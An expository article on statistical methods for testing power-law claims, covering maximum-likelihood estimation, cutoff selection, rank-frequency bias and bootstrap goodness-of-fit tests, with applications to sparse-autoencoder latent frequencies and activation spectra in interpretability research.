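# Testing power-law claims: statistical methods, the lesson of network science, and the exponents reported in neural network interpretability

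## What is a power law, and what kinds of claim use the name?

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, y = c·x^k, where c and the exponent k are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log c + k·log x, so a power law appears as a straight line with slope k on a plot with two logarithmic axes (a log-log plot). The best-known examples describe how often values of different sizes occur. City populations, word frequencies and personal fortunes all span several orders of magnitude, and the distribution of each looks roughly straight on a log-log plot. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, now report straight lines on log-log plots too. But many other curves look straight over a limited range, and which test can distinguish them from a power law depends on the exact claim.

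Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts human height with the sizes of American towns. The tallest man on record stood 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The largest American town is at least 150,000 times the size of the smallest. You can therefore predict a person's height fairly well from the average, but not a town's size.

### The density, the exceedance probability and the rank plot

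Let x be a positive quantity such as the population of a city. It has a power-law distribution if its probability density is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the density exponent. This cannot hold all the way down to zero, because the density would grow without limit. Every such claim therefore needs a lower cutoff, x_min, and concerns only the values above it. Choosing the constant so that the total probability is 1 gives

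p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min) · (x/x_min)^(−α), for x ≥ x_min and α > 1.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman note in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2007) that few real quantities obey a power law over their whole range, and that the exponent α typically lies between 2 and 3.

The density is awkward to plot, since it requires sorting the data into bins, and the bins in the tail hold few values. Many people plot the exceedance probability instead, the chance that a value is at least x. Integrating the density from x upwards gives

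P(x) = (x/x_min)^(−(α − 1)).

The exceedance plot is also a straight line on log-log axes, but a shallower one. A slope of −1.5 on this plot means α = 2.5.

A third plot dispenses with probabilities. Sort the n values from largest to smallest and plot each against its rank r. Exactly r of the values are at least as large as the r-th one, x_r (leaving ties aside), so r/n is an estimate of P(x_r). Setting the two equal and solving for x_r gives

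x_r ≈ x_min · (n/r)^(1/(α − 1)).

The r-th value thus falls as r^(−γ), with rank exponent γ = 1/(α − 1). Turned round, α = 1 + 1/γ.

In 1913 the physicist Felix Auerbach noticed that the r-th largest German city had about 1/r of the population of the largest (Altmann 2024, *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*). Dresden, the sixth largest, had 1/6.22 of Berlin's population, close to the predicted 1/6. This pattern corresponds to γ = 1, which gives an exceedance exponent of 1 and a density exponent of α = 2. A slightly steeper rank plot, with γ = 1.2, gives an exceedance exponent of 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83 and α ≈ 1.83. A steeper rank plot therefore means a smaller α and a larger share of the total in the few largest items.

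The small change in α from 2 to 1.83 makes little difference, but α = 2 is a threshold. Newman shows that a power law with α at or below 2 has an infinite mean. Any finite sample still has a finite average, but that average jumps whenever a much larger value appears, and it does not converge as the sample grows. A quantity with an upper limit cannot have an infinite mean. A share of tokens, for example, cannot exceed 1, so a power law for such shares must stop holding at or below 1, whatever its exponent.

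Altmann and some other authors write α for the rank exponent and γ for the density exponent, the reverse of the usage here. The three curves are equivalent if the power law is exact, but real data seldom follow one exactly, so different methods can give different exponents. Altmann estimated the rank exponent of word frequencies in *War and Peace* in three ways. A straight-line fit to the rank plot gave 1.44. Maximum likelihood (choosing the exponent that makes the data most probable) gave 1.84 when applied to the distribution of frequencies and then converted, and 1.20 when applied to the ranks. The many rare words dominate the first two fits, while the third gives more weight to the common words. The choice of method matters because frequency falls faster among the rare words than among the common ones, so no single line fits the whole vocabulary.

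There is a further, smaller discrepancy when sizes are whole-number counts. *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2019) shows that an exact power law in the rank plot then doesn't produce an exact power law in the distribution of sizes, and that the two agree only for large counts. With γ = 1, the share of items with count n is proportional to 1/(n(n + 1)) rather than the 1/n² of a pure power law. The first expression is half the second at a count of 1, about 9% lower at a count of 10 and 1% lower at a count of 100.

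### The rivals

Other distributions also cover a wide range and curve only slightly on log-log axes. The table gives the most important ones, in the form Clauset and colleagues use. Multiplying the shape by the constant gives a density that totals 1 above x_min, which is necessary for comparing how probable the same data are under two models.

| Distribution | Shape of the density above x_min | Constant | Heavy-tailed? |
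|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | x^(−α) | (α − 1)·x_min^(α − 1) | Yes |
| Power law with exponential cutoff | x^(−α)·exp(−λx) | λ^(1 − α) / Γ(1 − α, λ·x_min) | No |
| Exponential | exp(−λx) | λ·exp(λ·x_min) | No |
| Stretched exponential | x^(β − 1)·exp(−λx^β) | βλ·exp(λ·x_min^β) | Yes, if β < 1 |
| Lognormal | (1/x)·exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)) | √(2/(πσ²)) / erfc((ln x_min − μ)/(√2·σ)) | Yes |

Here Γ(·,·) is the upper incomplete gamma function and erfc is the complementary error function. Standard software computes both. For whole-number data, the power law is still proportional to x^(−α), but the normalizing constant becomes 1/ζ(α, x_min), where ζ(α, x_min) is the sum of n^(−α) over all whole numbers n ≥ x_min.

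A distribution is "heavy-tailed" if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so very large values are rare but not negligible. Suppose a power law with α = 2 and an exponential with the same x_min both have a tenth of their values above 10 times x_min. Above 100 times x_min, the power law still has one value in a hundred, while the exponential has one in a hundred billion. A heavy tail is a much weaker finding than a power law, because lognormals also have heavy tails, as the last column shows. A power law with a cutoff is not strictly heavy-tailed, because its exponential factor eventually dominates, but it may look just as heavy over the range of a given dataset.

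The lognormal is the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve, and it arises when many random factors multiply together. On log-log axes its density is a parabola. Its downward slope at x is 1 + (ln x − μ)/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x, so each tenfold increase in x steepens the slope by 2.3/σ². The bend is obvious when σ = 1, but when σ = 3 the slope changes by only about 0.26 per tenfold increase, which is easy to miss in noisy data. Newman gives real examples of several alternatives to a pure power law: sightings of North American bird species probably follow a lognormal, the number of entries in people's email address books seems to follow a stretched exponential, and the sizes of forest fires could follow a power law with a cutoff.

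"Scale-free" is a narrower term. It means that changing the unit of measurement changes the density only by a constant factor: p(bx) = g(b)·p(x) for every b. In Newman's example, if 2-kilobyte files are a quarter as common as 1-kilobyte files, then in a scale-free distribution 2-megabyte files are a quarter as common as 1-megabyte files. For a power law the factor is b^(−α), so α = 2 in this example. Newman proves that only power laws have this property. Network scientists use the term more loosely, and some accept regular variation, which requires a power law only in the limit of large values.

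### Sparse autoencoders, latents and spectra

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the list that passes from layer to layer has 768 entries. These entries are hard to interpret individually because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, summarised in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which holds that networks represent far more features than they have neurons by assigning the features to overlapping directions in the same space.

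A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes a list of activations a and computes

z = act(W_enc·a + b_enc), then â = W_dec·z + b_dec.

The first step, the encoder, turns the activations into a much longer list z, where "act" is a simple function that sets most entries to zero. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of fixed directions, the columns of W_dec, with the entries of z as weights. Those directions form the learned dictionary, and each entry of z is a latent. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared error between a and â small while keeping few latents active. One way to keep few active is to add a penalty for active latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a more direct method called TopK, which keeps the k largest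 latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. The paper's largest dictionary, trained on activations from GPT-4, had 16 million latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the SAEs Google has since released for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

The firing frequency of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. The firing frequencies of all the latents in a dictionary add up to the average number of latents active per token. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 latents with a target of 80 active at a time, which puts the average firing frequency near 0.5%. But Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, study latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, while Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens,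 and 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead. Frequencies can thus span about six orders of magnitude, a range that people often plot on log-log axes. The frequencies of rare latents are also poorly measured. Sun and colleagues counted firings over 100 million tokens for the SAEs they trained themselves, and in a sample of that size, a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens fires only about ten times.

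An activation spectrum describes the same activations without any dictionary. Each token's activations are a point in a space of, say, 768 dimensions, and the points for many tokens form a cloud that is long in some directions and thin in others. The cloud's covariance matrix describes how the 768 entries vary together, and its eigenvalues are the variances along the cloud's principal axes. The spectrum is the list of these eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep spectrum means that a few directions account for most of the variation. Researchers compute the spectrum of a weight matrix in much the same way, by multiplying the matrix by its transpose and taking the eigenvalues of the result.

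### Three claims under one name

Exponents reported for neural networks come from three kinds of claim:

- (a) The values of some quantity follow a power-law distribution. "The firing frequencies of latents have a power-law tail" is a claim of this kind.
- (b) The sorted eigenvalues of a matrix fall as a power of their rank.
- (c) One quantity falls as a power of another, as when the reconstruction error of an SAE falls as its dictionary grows.

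Newman explains the long-standing distinction between (a) and (c) in a footnote. Gravity weakens as the inverse square of distance, which is a power law with exponent 2 but not a distribution of anything. Altmann finds both kinds in the same cities. Their populations roughly follow a power-law distribution, and the economic output of American cities is roughly proportional to population raised to the power 1.12.

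To run the standard test for (a), an analyst fits a power law to the data and draws many artificial datasets from the fit. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that lie at least as far from the fitted curve as the real data do. The test assumes that each value is an independent draw from one distribution. This is only approximately true of firing frequencies, because the latents of a dictionary are trained together to explain the same activations, and under TopK their frequencies must add up to k. But there are thousands of latents, and treating each as a draw is at least a sensible starting point.

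Treating values as independent draws is much less sensible for eigenvalues, which all come from one calculation on one matrix. The size of the matrix fixes how many there are, their sum is the total variance, and neighbouring eigenvalues of random matrices tend to be spaced apart where independent draws would clump. A spectrum can therefore be far smoother than a random sample. Suppose the eigenvalues fall exactly as 1/r, so that the first is twice the second. In independent samples from the matching distribution, with α = 2, the largest value is more than ten times the second one time in ten. A test that allows for that much scatter may pass a spectrum whose bends are much larger than its measurement error. The p-value is therefore not valid for eigenvalues, though the conversion between γ and α still holds because it is only algebra about the shape of a curve. A smooth downward curve is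 not evidence of a power law in itself either, because, as Altmann points out, a ranked list falls by construction.

In claim (c), the experimenter chooses the dictionary sizes, trains one SAE at each and measures the error, so the data are not a random sample and there are only as many points as training runs. The rule that α must exceed 1 does not apply, because it exists to make probabilities add up, and an error can fall as the 0.1th power of dictionary size. The test should check whether the error at a given size follows the proposed curve, under a stated model of the scatter around it. Altmann shows that fitting a straight line to the logarithms by least squares is the maximum-likelihood method if the scatter is lognormal and equally wide at every size. Least squares can therefore be the right method for an error curve, even though Clauset and colleagues reject it for distributions.

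The alternatives to test also differ. A power law fitted to an error curve has to be compared with other curves, most importantly one that adds a constant: y = c·x^(−b) + e, where e is a loss floor, the error that no increase in size removes. Gao and colleagues found that including a floor substantially improved their fits. If a floor exists, the log-log line must eventually flatten, and an analyst who leaves out e will report an exponent that is too small.

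## How should a power-law exponent be estimated?

Least squares suits some error curves, but analysts have mostly applied it to distributions, where it can give badly wrong estimates. This practice dates to the economist Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth at the end of the 19th century. An analyst sorts the values into bins, plots the share in each bin against size on log-log axes, fits the straight line with the smallest total squared error, and takes the absolute value of its slope as α.

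### Straight lines through histograms

Clauset and colleagues tested several ways of estimating the exponent α on each of two artificial data sets. One contained 10,000 whole numbers and the other 10,000 continuous values, both drawn from power laws with α = 2.5 and x_min = 1.

| Method | Whole numbers | Continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| Line through histogram, equal bins | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.39 ± 0.05 |
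| Line through histogram, logarithmic bins | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.19 ± 0.02 |
| Line through exceedance plot, equal bins | 2.37 ± 0.02 | 2.480 ± 0.004 |
| Line through exceedance plot, no bins | 2.570 ± 0.006 | 2.4869 ± 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood, continuous formula | 4.46 ± 0.03 | 2.50 ± 0.02 |
| Maximum likelihood, whole-number formula | 2.49 ± 0.02 | 2.19 ± 0.01 |

The lines through histograms give exponents between about 1.2 and 1.5, and their error bars are too small to show how far off they are. The estimate of 1.19, for example, is 65 standard errors from the true value of 2.5. Goldstein, Morris and Yen had already found similar errors in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, using 50 samples of 10,000 whole numbers each, again with α = 2.5. On average, a line through the whole histogram gave 1.59, and a line through logarithmic bins gave 1.78. Maximum likelihood gave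 2.50, as did a line through just the first five points of the histogram, although that line's estimates scattered more than twice as widely.

The five-point result suggests that the error comes from the tail. A sample of 10,000 whole numbers with α = 2.5 should contain the number 1 about 7,450 times and the number 10 about 24 times, but the number 100 only 0.07 times, or about once in every 13 samples. If 100 does not occur, its point is missing from the plot because zero has no logarithm. If it does occur, the plot shows a count of one, which is about 13 times the expected count. Most values beyond about 35 are likewise either missing or plotted too high. Those that are plotted form a flat row along the bottom, and least squares gives each of them as much weight as the point for 1. The row makes the fitted line too shallow, so the estimate of α is too small.

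Exceedance plots give better estimates because each point is based on all the values above it, which smooths out the noise. But neighbouring points then share nearly all their data, and the usual formula for a slope's standard error assumes they are independent. The estimate of 2.4869 ± 0.0003 is therefore good, but its error bar is far too small, since the true value is more than 40 standard errors away. The fitted line also may not equal 1 at x_min, although an exceedance probability must.

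Many papers defend such a fit by quoting R², the share of the variation in the plotted points that the line accounts for. A low R² would count against a power law, but Clauset and colleagues point out that R² is rarely low, whatever the true distribution. A least-squares line through evenly spaced points on one arm of the lognormal's parabola, starting at the peak, has an R² of 0.94, even though the slope at the peak is zero. If the points instead cover a stretch where the slope doubles, such as from an exponent of 2 to an exponent of 4, R² is 0.993, which would pass as an excellent fit even though the curve is nothing like a power law.

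### Maximum likelihood for continuous values

Maximum likelihood avoids the plot altogether. Suppose there are n independent values x_1, …, x_n, all at or above a known x_min. The likelihood of a given α is the product of the n densities, and its logarithm is

L(α) = n·ln(α − 1) − n·ln x_min − α·Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

Raising α increases the first term and makes the last one more negative, so there is a single peak in between. At the peak the derivative is zero:

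n/(α − 1) − Σ ln(x_i/x_min) = 0, which gives α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

The hat marks an estimate. The quantity α̂ − 1 is one divided by the average logarithm of x/x_min. Statisticians call this the Hill estimator, one of several estimators used in extreme value theory.

The standard error comes from the sharpness of the peak. If L(α) drops steeply on both sides, only a narrow range of exponents is compatible with the data. The second derivative of L is −n/(α − 1)², and for large samples the variance of the estimate is one divided by the size of this number. The standard error is therefore

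σ ≈ (α̂ − 1)/√n.

As an example, a sample has the seven values 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.7, 4.0 and 9.0, with x_min = 1. Their natural logarithms are 0.095, 0.262, 0.470, 0.693, 0.993, 1.386 and 2.197, and their sum is about 6.10. The estimated exponent is therefore α̂ = 1 + 7/6.10 ≈ 2.15, with a standard error of σ ≈ 1.15/√7 ≈ 0.43. One extreme value has limited influence because the estimate uses only the logarithms of the data. Replacing 9.0 with 90 lowers the estimate to 1.83, which is within one standard error of the original.

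Seven values are too few for a reliable estimate, and the large-sample formula understates the uncertainty. Corral and Deluca (2013), in *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions*, show that α̂ − 1 is on average too large by a factor of n/(n − 1). Correcting for this lowers the estimate from 2.15 to 1.98. Their exact formula for the standard error gives about 0.60 instead of 0.43. Both corrections shrink quickly as the sample grows, and Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 values as a rough minimum.

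Maximum likelihood also returns an exponent even when the data don't follow a power law. Corral and Deluca point out that the values enter the formula only through their geometric mean, which is 2.39 for the seven values above. Seven copies of 2.39 would therefore give the same α̂ and the same error bar. Checking whether a power law fits at all requires a separate goodness-of-fit test.

### Whole-number data

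For counts, with their constant 1/ζ(α, x_min), the log-likelihood becomes

L(α) = −n·ln ζ(α, x_min) − α·Σ ln x_i.

No closed formula gives the peak, but a computer finds it easily. The standard error again comes from the curvature there:

σ = 1/√(n·[ζ''/ζ − (ζ'/ζ)²]),

where the primes are derivatives with respect to α and all the functions take the values α̂ and x_min.

Clauset and colleagues also give a shortcut. If each whole number is a rounded continuous value, then a count of 6 stands for everything between 5.5 and 6.5, so the range really begins half a unit below x_min. Putting x_min − ½ in place of x_min in the continuous formula gives

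α̂ ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/(x_min − ½)).

They found the half-unit shortcut accurate to about 1% once x_min is at least 6. Without the shift, the continuous formula needs an x_min of about 100 to be as accurate. In the table above, where x_min is 1, the unshifted formula returns 4.46 for a true exponent of 2.5. The shortcut would give about 2.0 for the same data, which is too low. Only the exact version is accurate when most of the data are small counts.

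### Choosing where the power law starts

All these formulas assume that x_min is known, but in practice the analyst has to find it. Clauset and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong x_min on 5,000 artificial datasets of 2,500 values each, in which the power law starts at 100. As the assumed x_min falls below 100, the average estimate of α quickly moves away from the true value, because the fit includes values that do not follow the power law. The estimate worsens more slowly as x_min rises above 100, because the fit only discards good data.

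People used to pick the point where the plot starts to look straight, or where α̂ stops changing. Clauset and colleagues recommend an automatic rule based on the KS distance, the largest gap D between the observed and fitted cumulative curves. In the seven-value example that gap is at 1.6. Five of the seven values, or 71%, are at least that large, while the fitted curve gives 58%, so D ≈ 0.13. The rule goes as follows:

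1. Take one of the observed values as a candidate for x_min and drop everything below it.
2. Estimate α from the remaining values by maximum likelihood.
3. Compute D between those values and the fitted curve.
4. Repeat for every other candidate, and keep the x_min with the smallest D.

D should grow as the cutoff moves away from the right value in either direction. A cutoff that is too low includes data that don't follow the power law, and one that is far too high leaves so few values that chance alone produces large gaps between the data and the fit. In tests on data that follow an exponential below x_min and a power law above it, the rule recovered the cutoff well when the power-law part had about 1,000 or more values.

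The KS distance is insensitive to discrepancies at the far end of the tail, where both curves are close to zero. The Python package described in *Powerlaw* (2013) also lets users choose the Kuiper or Anderson-Darling distance. Clauset and colleagues found that the Kuiper distance gives very similar results to the KS distance, while the Anderson-Darling distance can overestimate x_min by a factor of ten or more.

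A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in x_min and α. Each repetition draws n values at random, with replacement, from the full original dataset, reruns the whole procedure on them, including the search for x_min, and records both estimates. After about 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of the recorded values for each parameter serves as its error.

### What critics found about the KS rule

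For a decade the rule was widely used with little theory behind it. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018) supplied some in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, starting with the easiest case, in which every value follows an exact power law. The best choice there is to keep all the data. But the rule discards more than a quarter of the values about one time in four, and more than half of them 8.4% of the time, because some smaller subset happens to lie closer to its own fitted curve. As a result, the variance of the estimated exponent is about 88% higher than with all the data, and the typical error (root mean square) is 37% higher.

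The estimates also don't follow a bell curve, even in very large samples. Suppose an analyst treats the selected x_min as known and reports α̂ ± 1.96(α̂ − 1)/√k, where k is the number of values kept. Drees and colleagues found that this supposed 95% interval misses the true exponent more than 8% of the time in samples of 100 or 1,000. For a pure power law, they computed the right multiplier, about 2.74 with the full sample size rather than k under the root. Nobody knows it for real data. The bootstrap at least repeats the choice of x_min, which the simple formula ignores.

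Critics disagree about whether the rule tends to set the cutoff, x_min, too high or too low. Drees and colleagues found that it often sets x_min too high, and the review *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) cites simulations in which a related method, based on quantiles, does the same. In Corral and Deluca's simulations with a true power-law tail, the rule sometimes set x_min well below the start of the tail, and the goodness-of-fit test then wrongly rejected the power law. They add that a poorly fitting shape may not increase D by more than the extra data reduce it.

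Both complaints can be true, because the result depends on how the data behave below the tail. If there is a sharp kink where the tail begins, the rule tends to discard too much data. In one example from Drees and colleagues, the exponent changes abruptly at the median, and the typical error with 2,000 values was 23% larger than it would have been with the true cutoff. If the transition is smooth, the rule tends to keep too much data. In their simulated networks, the typical error exceeded the best achievable by 6.8% when the settings came from links between pages of the Chinese site Baidu, and by 50% when they came from Facebook wall posts.

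Corral and Deluca instead compute a goodness-of-fit p-value by simulation for each candidate cutoff, then take the lowest cutoff whose p-value exceeds a set level such as 0.20. This keeps as much data as the test allows, though the analyst chooses the level.

Whole-number data cause a further problem for a common variant of the KS rule, which Wang (2026) analyses in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*. This variant applies the continuous formula to the k largest values and searches over k. When many values tie at the threshold, it can keep some and drop the rest. Each tied value adds one to the count but nothing to the sum of logarithms, so α̂ rises steadily as k increases through the tie, then drops sharply when k reaches the next lower value. Wang applied the method to 3,440 lists of degrees from real networks (a node's degree is its number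 of connections). In 9.9% of them, moving from one end of the selected tie to the other took α̂ across 3, the boundary between finite and infinite variance. In a physics co-authorship network, α̂ was 7.05 with an unrestricted search and 4.02 with a restricted one.

More data do not remove the problem. In a standard model of growing networks, Wang proves that the number of values kept grows only as n^(2/(α + 1)). For α = 3 that is the square root of n, so a network of a million nodes would leave on the order of a thousand values. With so few values kept, the bias from the gaps between whole numbers and from the imperfect power law at moderate degrees is as large as the sampling error, and both shrink at the same rate as the network grows. The estimate therefore converges on the right exponent, but the usual confidence interval stays off-centre. The exact whole-number formula removes the dependence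 on ties, but in this model it still leaves the bias from the imperfect tail.

### Upper limits and exponents of 1 or less

The formulas so far let x grow without bound, which is why they need α > 1. If the values have an upper limit x_max, as shares of tokens do, the total probability is finite for any exponent. Corral and Deluca give the density of this truncated power law:

p(x) = (α − 1)/(x_min^(1 − α) − x_max^(1 − α)) · x^(−α), for x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max,

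with 1/(x·ln(x_max/x_min)) in the special case α = 1. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives an equation for α̂ that a computer can solve. With r = x_min/x_max, it is

1/(α̂ − 1) + r^(α̂ − 1)·ln r/(1 − r^(α̂ − 1)) = (1/n)·Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

The second term on the left corrects for the missing tail. It vanishes as x_max goes to infinity, leaving the earlier formula.

If the seven values from before come from a quantity that cannot exceed 10, the estimate drops from 2.15 to about 1.66, because the absence of values above 10 is no longer evidence of a steep decline. The standard error, from Corral and Deluca's formula for the truncated case, rises from 0.43 to about 0.60. The density of a truncated power law is still a straight line on log-log axes, but its exceedance curve bends downwards near x_max, so a bend there is not by itself evidence against a power law.

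x_max is usually unknown as well. For a fixed set of data, its maximum-likelihood estimate is the largest observed value, which makes the truncated model look better than it should. Corral and Deluca therefore suggest comparing the truncated and untruncated fits with the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalizes extra parameters. If the power law might end before the largest value, they search over pairs of limits. Among the ranges with an acceptable p-value, they choose either the one containing the most data or the one with the largest ratio of x_max to x_min. Extending the KS rule to both limits did not work because the resulting upper limit was highly unstable.

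*Fitting Power-laws in empirical data with estimators that work for all exponents* (Hanel, Corominas-Murtra and colleagues, 2016) extends the same idea to whole numbers and other discrete values. If the possible values are z_1, …, z_W, the probability of z_i is z_i^(−α) divided by the sum of z_j^(−α) over all W values. This sum is finite for any α because it has finitely many terms. The maximum-likelihood exponent is the α at which the average of ln z under the model equals its average in the data.

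Hanel and colleagues tested their estimator by drawing 10,000 values at a time from the numbers 1 to 1,000, using 400 exponents between 0 and 4. Its estimates stayed close to the true exponent throughout. The standard estimator, which assumes no upper limit, worked equally well between 1.5 and 3.5 but not outside that range. On real data the two mostly agree, but they differed on the number of links to websites. Clauset and colleagues had reported an exponent of 2.34, while Hanel and colleagues got 2.12 when they reran the standard method and 1.72 with their own.

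### When the ranks come from the counts

Applying the same estimators to a rank plot can be circular. For word frequencies, this means replacing each word in a text with its rank, so that every "the" becomes a 1, and fitting a power law to the resulting list of numbers to estimate the rank exponent γ. But words have no natural order, so their ranks come from the same counts that the fit is supposed to explain.

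Pilgrim and Hills (2020), in *Bias in Zipf's Law Estimators*, measured the effect by generating samples of 100,000 draws from power laws with 100 different rank exponents between 1 and 2. They ranked the outcomes in each sample by frequency and applied the standard estimator. It strongly overestimated the exponent whenever the true value was below about 1.5. Natural language has exponents close to 1, well inside this range.

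A simulation by Corral and colleagues shows where the bias comes from. They drew a million tokens from a power law with γ = 1.2 and no upper limit on rank. The sample contained 133,146 different types, so the observed ranks stop there, but about 8% of the draws should have a higher true rank, sometimes enormously higher. Most of those types appear only once, and each gets the next unused observed rank, which is far smaller than its true rank. This makes the average logarithm of the rank too small, and because the estimator divides by that average, the exponent comes out too large. The fit gave 1.199 with the true ranks and 1.221 with the observed ranks. With the observed ranks, the goodness-of-fit test also rejected a power law at every cutoff, although the data came from an exact one. At higher exponents, fewer draws fall on very rare types, so the bias shrinks.

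Pilgrim and Hills trace the bias to the likelihood. The standard version assumes that the most frequent type in the sample is also the most probable, the second most frequent is the second most probable, and so on. Suppose six types occur 10, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times. The data don't show which of the two types with three occurrences is more probable, and the type with two occurrences might be more probable than both. A correct likelihood sums the probability of the data over all 6! = 720 possible true orderings, which lowers the estimate from 1.27 to 1.16.

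The number of orderings grows very quickly with the number of types, W. Even the best known exact algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as W·2^W, which is infeasible for a vocabulary of more than 1,000 words. Researchers have proposed several ways around this.

Piantadosi (2014) proposed splitting a text into two parts and taking the word ranks from one and the frequencies from the other. If a word is over-represented by chance in the first part, that error doesn't carry over to its frequency in the second. But both parts miss most of the rarest words, so the ranks in the tail are still too low.

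The estimator of Hanel and colleagues uses a finite list of possible outcomes, which reduces the bias if the length of the list is known. The size of a writer's vocabulary is unknown, and Pilgrim and Hills note that the length chosen can change the result substantially. The method suits a sparse autoencoder better because the number of latents is known. The estimator still treats the observed frequency order as the true one, and Hanel and colleagues suggest leaving out the least frequent types, whose order is the least certain.

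Corral and colleagues recommend fitting the distribution of sizes, with each type's count as the variable. A count of 7 is larger than a count of 6 in any sample, so the ordering problem disappears. In their simulation, γ = 1.2 corresponds to α = 1.833, and the whole-number fit gave α = 1.86 ± 0.01, or γ ≈ 1.16. The small error comes from the low counts, where the two forms of the law differ. When the counts followed an exact power law, the fit gave α = 1.835 ± 0.004. The drawback is a smaller dataset, with 133,146 types instead of a million tokens.

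Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2015) used this approach in *Large-scale analysis of Zipf's law in English texts*, fitting all counts from 1 upwards in 31,075 texts from Project Gutenberg. A power law in the exceedance probability, which corresponds to a straight rank plot, was acceptable for about 40% of the texts, but a power law in the share of words with each count was acceptable for only 15%.

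Pilgrim and Hills use approximate Bayesian computation, which replaces the intractable likelihood with simulation. They pick a trial exponent, draw an artificial text of the same length as the real one, rank its words by their counts as in the real text, and measure how far apart the two rank curves are. The comparison is fair because the artificial ranks have the same distortion as the real ones. In each round, they keep the 40% of 256 trial exponents that came closest and draw new ones near them. After ten rounds, the remaining exponents cluster around the estimate. On artificial data with exponents between 1 and 2, the method removed most of the bias.

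This method did not settle the exponent for real books. Pilgrim and Hills tried two versions, one that compares the whole rank curves and one that compares only an average of log ranks. Both work well on artificial power laws, but for *Moby Dick* they gave exponents of 1.25 and 1.16, with the standard estimator in between at 1.19. The three estimates fell in the same order in all five books. For *A Tale of Two Cities*, the two versions gave 1.27 and 1.17, the standard estimator gave 1.21, and the estimator of Hanel and colleagues gave 1.04.

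If words were independent draws from a single power law, the two simulation methods should agree. Pilgrim and Hills conclude that this model is wrong for language, so there is no true exponent, and each distance measure gives more weight to different parts of the curve. They suggest that an ordinary least-squares line may even be the better choice for someone who only wants to describe how observed frequency falls with observed rank. The slope of that line is not an estimate of the underlying probabilities.

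## When do data rule a power law out?

The estimators above return an exponent whether or not the data follow a power law, and a plot isn't enough to tell whether they do. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, all with a lower cutoff of 15, and all three samples looked roughly straight on log-log axes. An analyst therefore has to test whether the data stray further from their fitted curve than a true power-law sample of the same size would stray from its own by chance.

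Many researchers publish power-law claims without taking this step. According to *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018), many authors say they use the method of Clauset and colleagues when they have only fitted an exponent by maximum likelihood.

### The bootstrap test

The test compares the KS distance D of the real data with the distances of artificial datasets that do follow a power law. Suppose there are n values, of which n_tail lie at or above the chosen x_min. For continuous data, the procedure is:

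1. Fit x_min and α to the real data and record D.
2. Build an artificial dataset of n values. For each value, with probability n_tail/n, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute x = x_min·(1 − u)^(−1/(α̂ − 1)), which follows the fitted power law. Otherwise, copy a randomly chosen real value from below x_min.
3. Fit the artificial dataset from scratch, including a new search for x_min, and record its distance from its own fitted curve.
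4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose distance is larger than D.

Statisticians call this a semiparametric bootstrap because it generates the tail from a formula and copies the remaining values from the data. Copying those values allows the search for x_min to go wrong on the artificial data in the same ways as on the real data.

A large p-value means that chance could easily explain the gap, and a small one counts against the power law. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. Even a perfect test with this threshold wrongly rejects about ten in every 100 datasets that follow power laws.

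The seven-value example above had D ≈ 0.13 with x_min known to be 1. In samples of seven from a true power law, D exceeds about 0.35 one time in ten, so those values pass easily. Seven copies of 2.39 give the same estimated exponent, but the fitted curve puts only 37% of values at or above 2.39, while the sample has all of them there. D is therefore 0.63, and the test rejects the power law.

The precision of the p-value depends on the number of artificial datasets. With B datasets, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/B), which is largest at p = 0.5. To keep the error within ε for any p, the analyst needs at least 1/(4ε²) datasets, or 2,500 for an error of 0.01. The `bootstrap_p` function in the R package poweRlaw generates only 100 by default. If the true p-value is 0.1, the error is then about 0.03, so the estimated p-value of a borderline dataset could fall on either side of the threshold.

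### Why the standard tables are wrong

The simulation is necessary because the tables of critical KS distances in statistics textbooks assume that the analyst fixed the curve before seeing the data. A curve fitted to a sample lies closer to that sample than the true curve does, so the KS distance hardly ever reaches the tabulated value when the data follow a power law, and in many cases it doesn't reach that value even when they don't.

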